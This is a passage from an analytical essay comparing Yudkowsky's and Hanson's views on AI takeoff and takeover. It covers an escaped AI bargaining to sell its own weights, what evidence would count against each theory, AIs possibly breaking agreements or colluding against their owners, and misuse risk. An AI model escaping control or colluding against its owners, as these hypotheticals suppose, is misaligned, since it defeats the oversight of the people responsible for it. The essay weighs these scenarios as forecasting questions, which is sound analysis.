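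The AI would have trouble enforcing the bargain too. It can't sue a buyer that takes the weights and doesn't pay, and a buyer that pays first can't be sure what it will get. Distrust should be an even larger obstacle, because the buyer would be installing the escaped AI on its own computers. The AI might value being installed there more than the money.

### What would count against each side

In 2008 Yudkowsky listed some outcomes his theory ruled out. An AI that improves itself would not climb quickly to the level of a very smart human and then stop. Programmers would not be able to push an AI smoothly past that level without setting off an intelligence explosion. The world would not fill with specialised AIs that trade skills and improve together, none of them as broadly able as a person. He said even smooth progress to average human ability would count against his theory to some degree.

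That milder embarrassment has arguably happened, since developers have improved their models through many rounds of training without a sudden jump. The specialised AIs did not take over, because the leading models are general. METR estimated that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which could mean either the start of an explosion or rapid but steady growth. If AI takes over most AI research, Yudkowsky's case for a lone winner will be seriously weakened if several companies still stay close together, and Hanson's case will be seriously weakened if one company leaves the others behind despite selling them its methods.

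Hanson published no such list, but he argued that people should test a theory on familiar cases before applying it to the distant future. His confidence in trade among selfish AIs would weaken if AIs working for different companies regularly broke agreements or joined forces against their owners, and extra policing did not stop them. Assadi's confidence would weaken if AIs that owned property supported taking property from those who were no longer useful.

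People who fear an AI race should become less worried if competitors match one another's pauses, and more worried if they use a rival's pause to get ahead. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would look weaker if governments came to depend on AI for most of their income but remained just as responsive to voters. Jedlička's argument would look weaker if large protests and elections did not slow the replacement of people.

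The risk of misuse is easier to estimate when many people have the technology. If a thousand owners each had a one in a thousand chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the chance of going five years without one would be less than 1%, so five years without a catastrophe would be good evidence that the risk per owner was lower. With six owners, the chance would be about 97%, so five years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of a lower risk.
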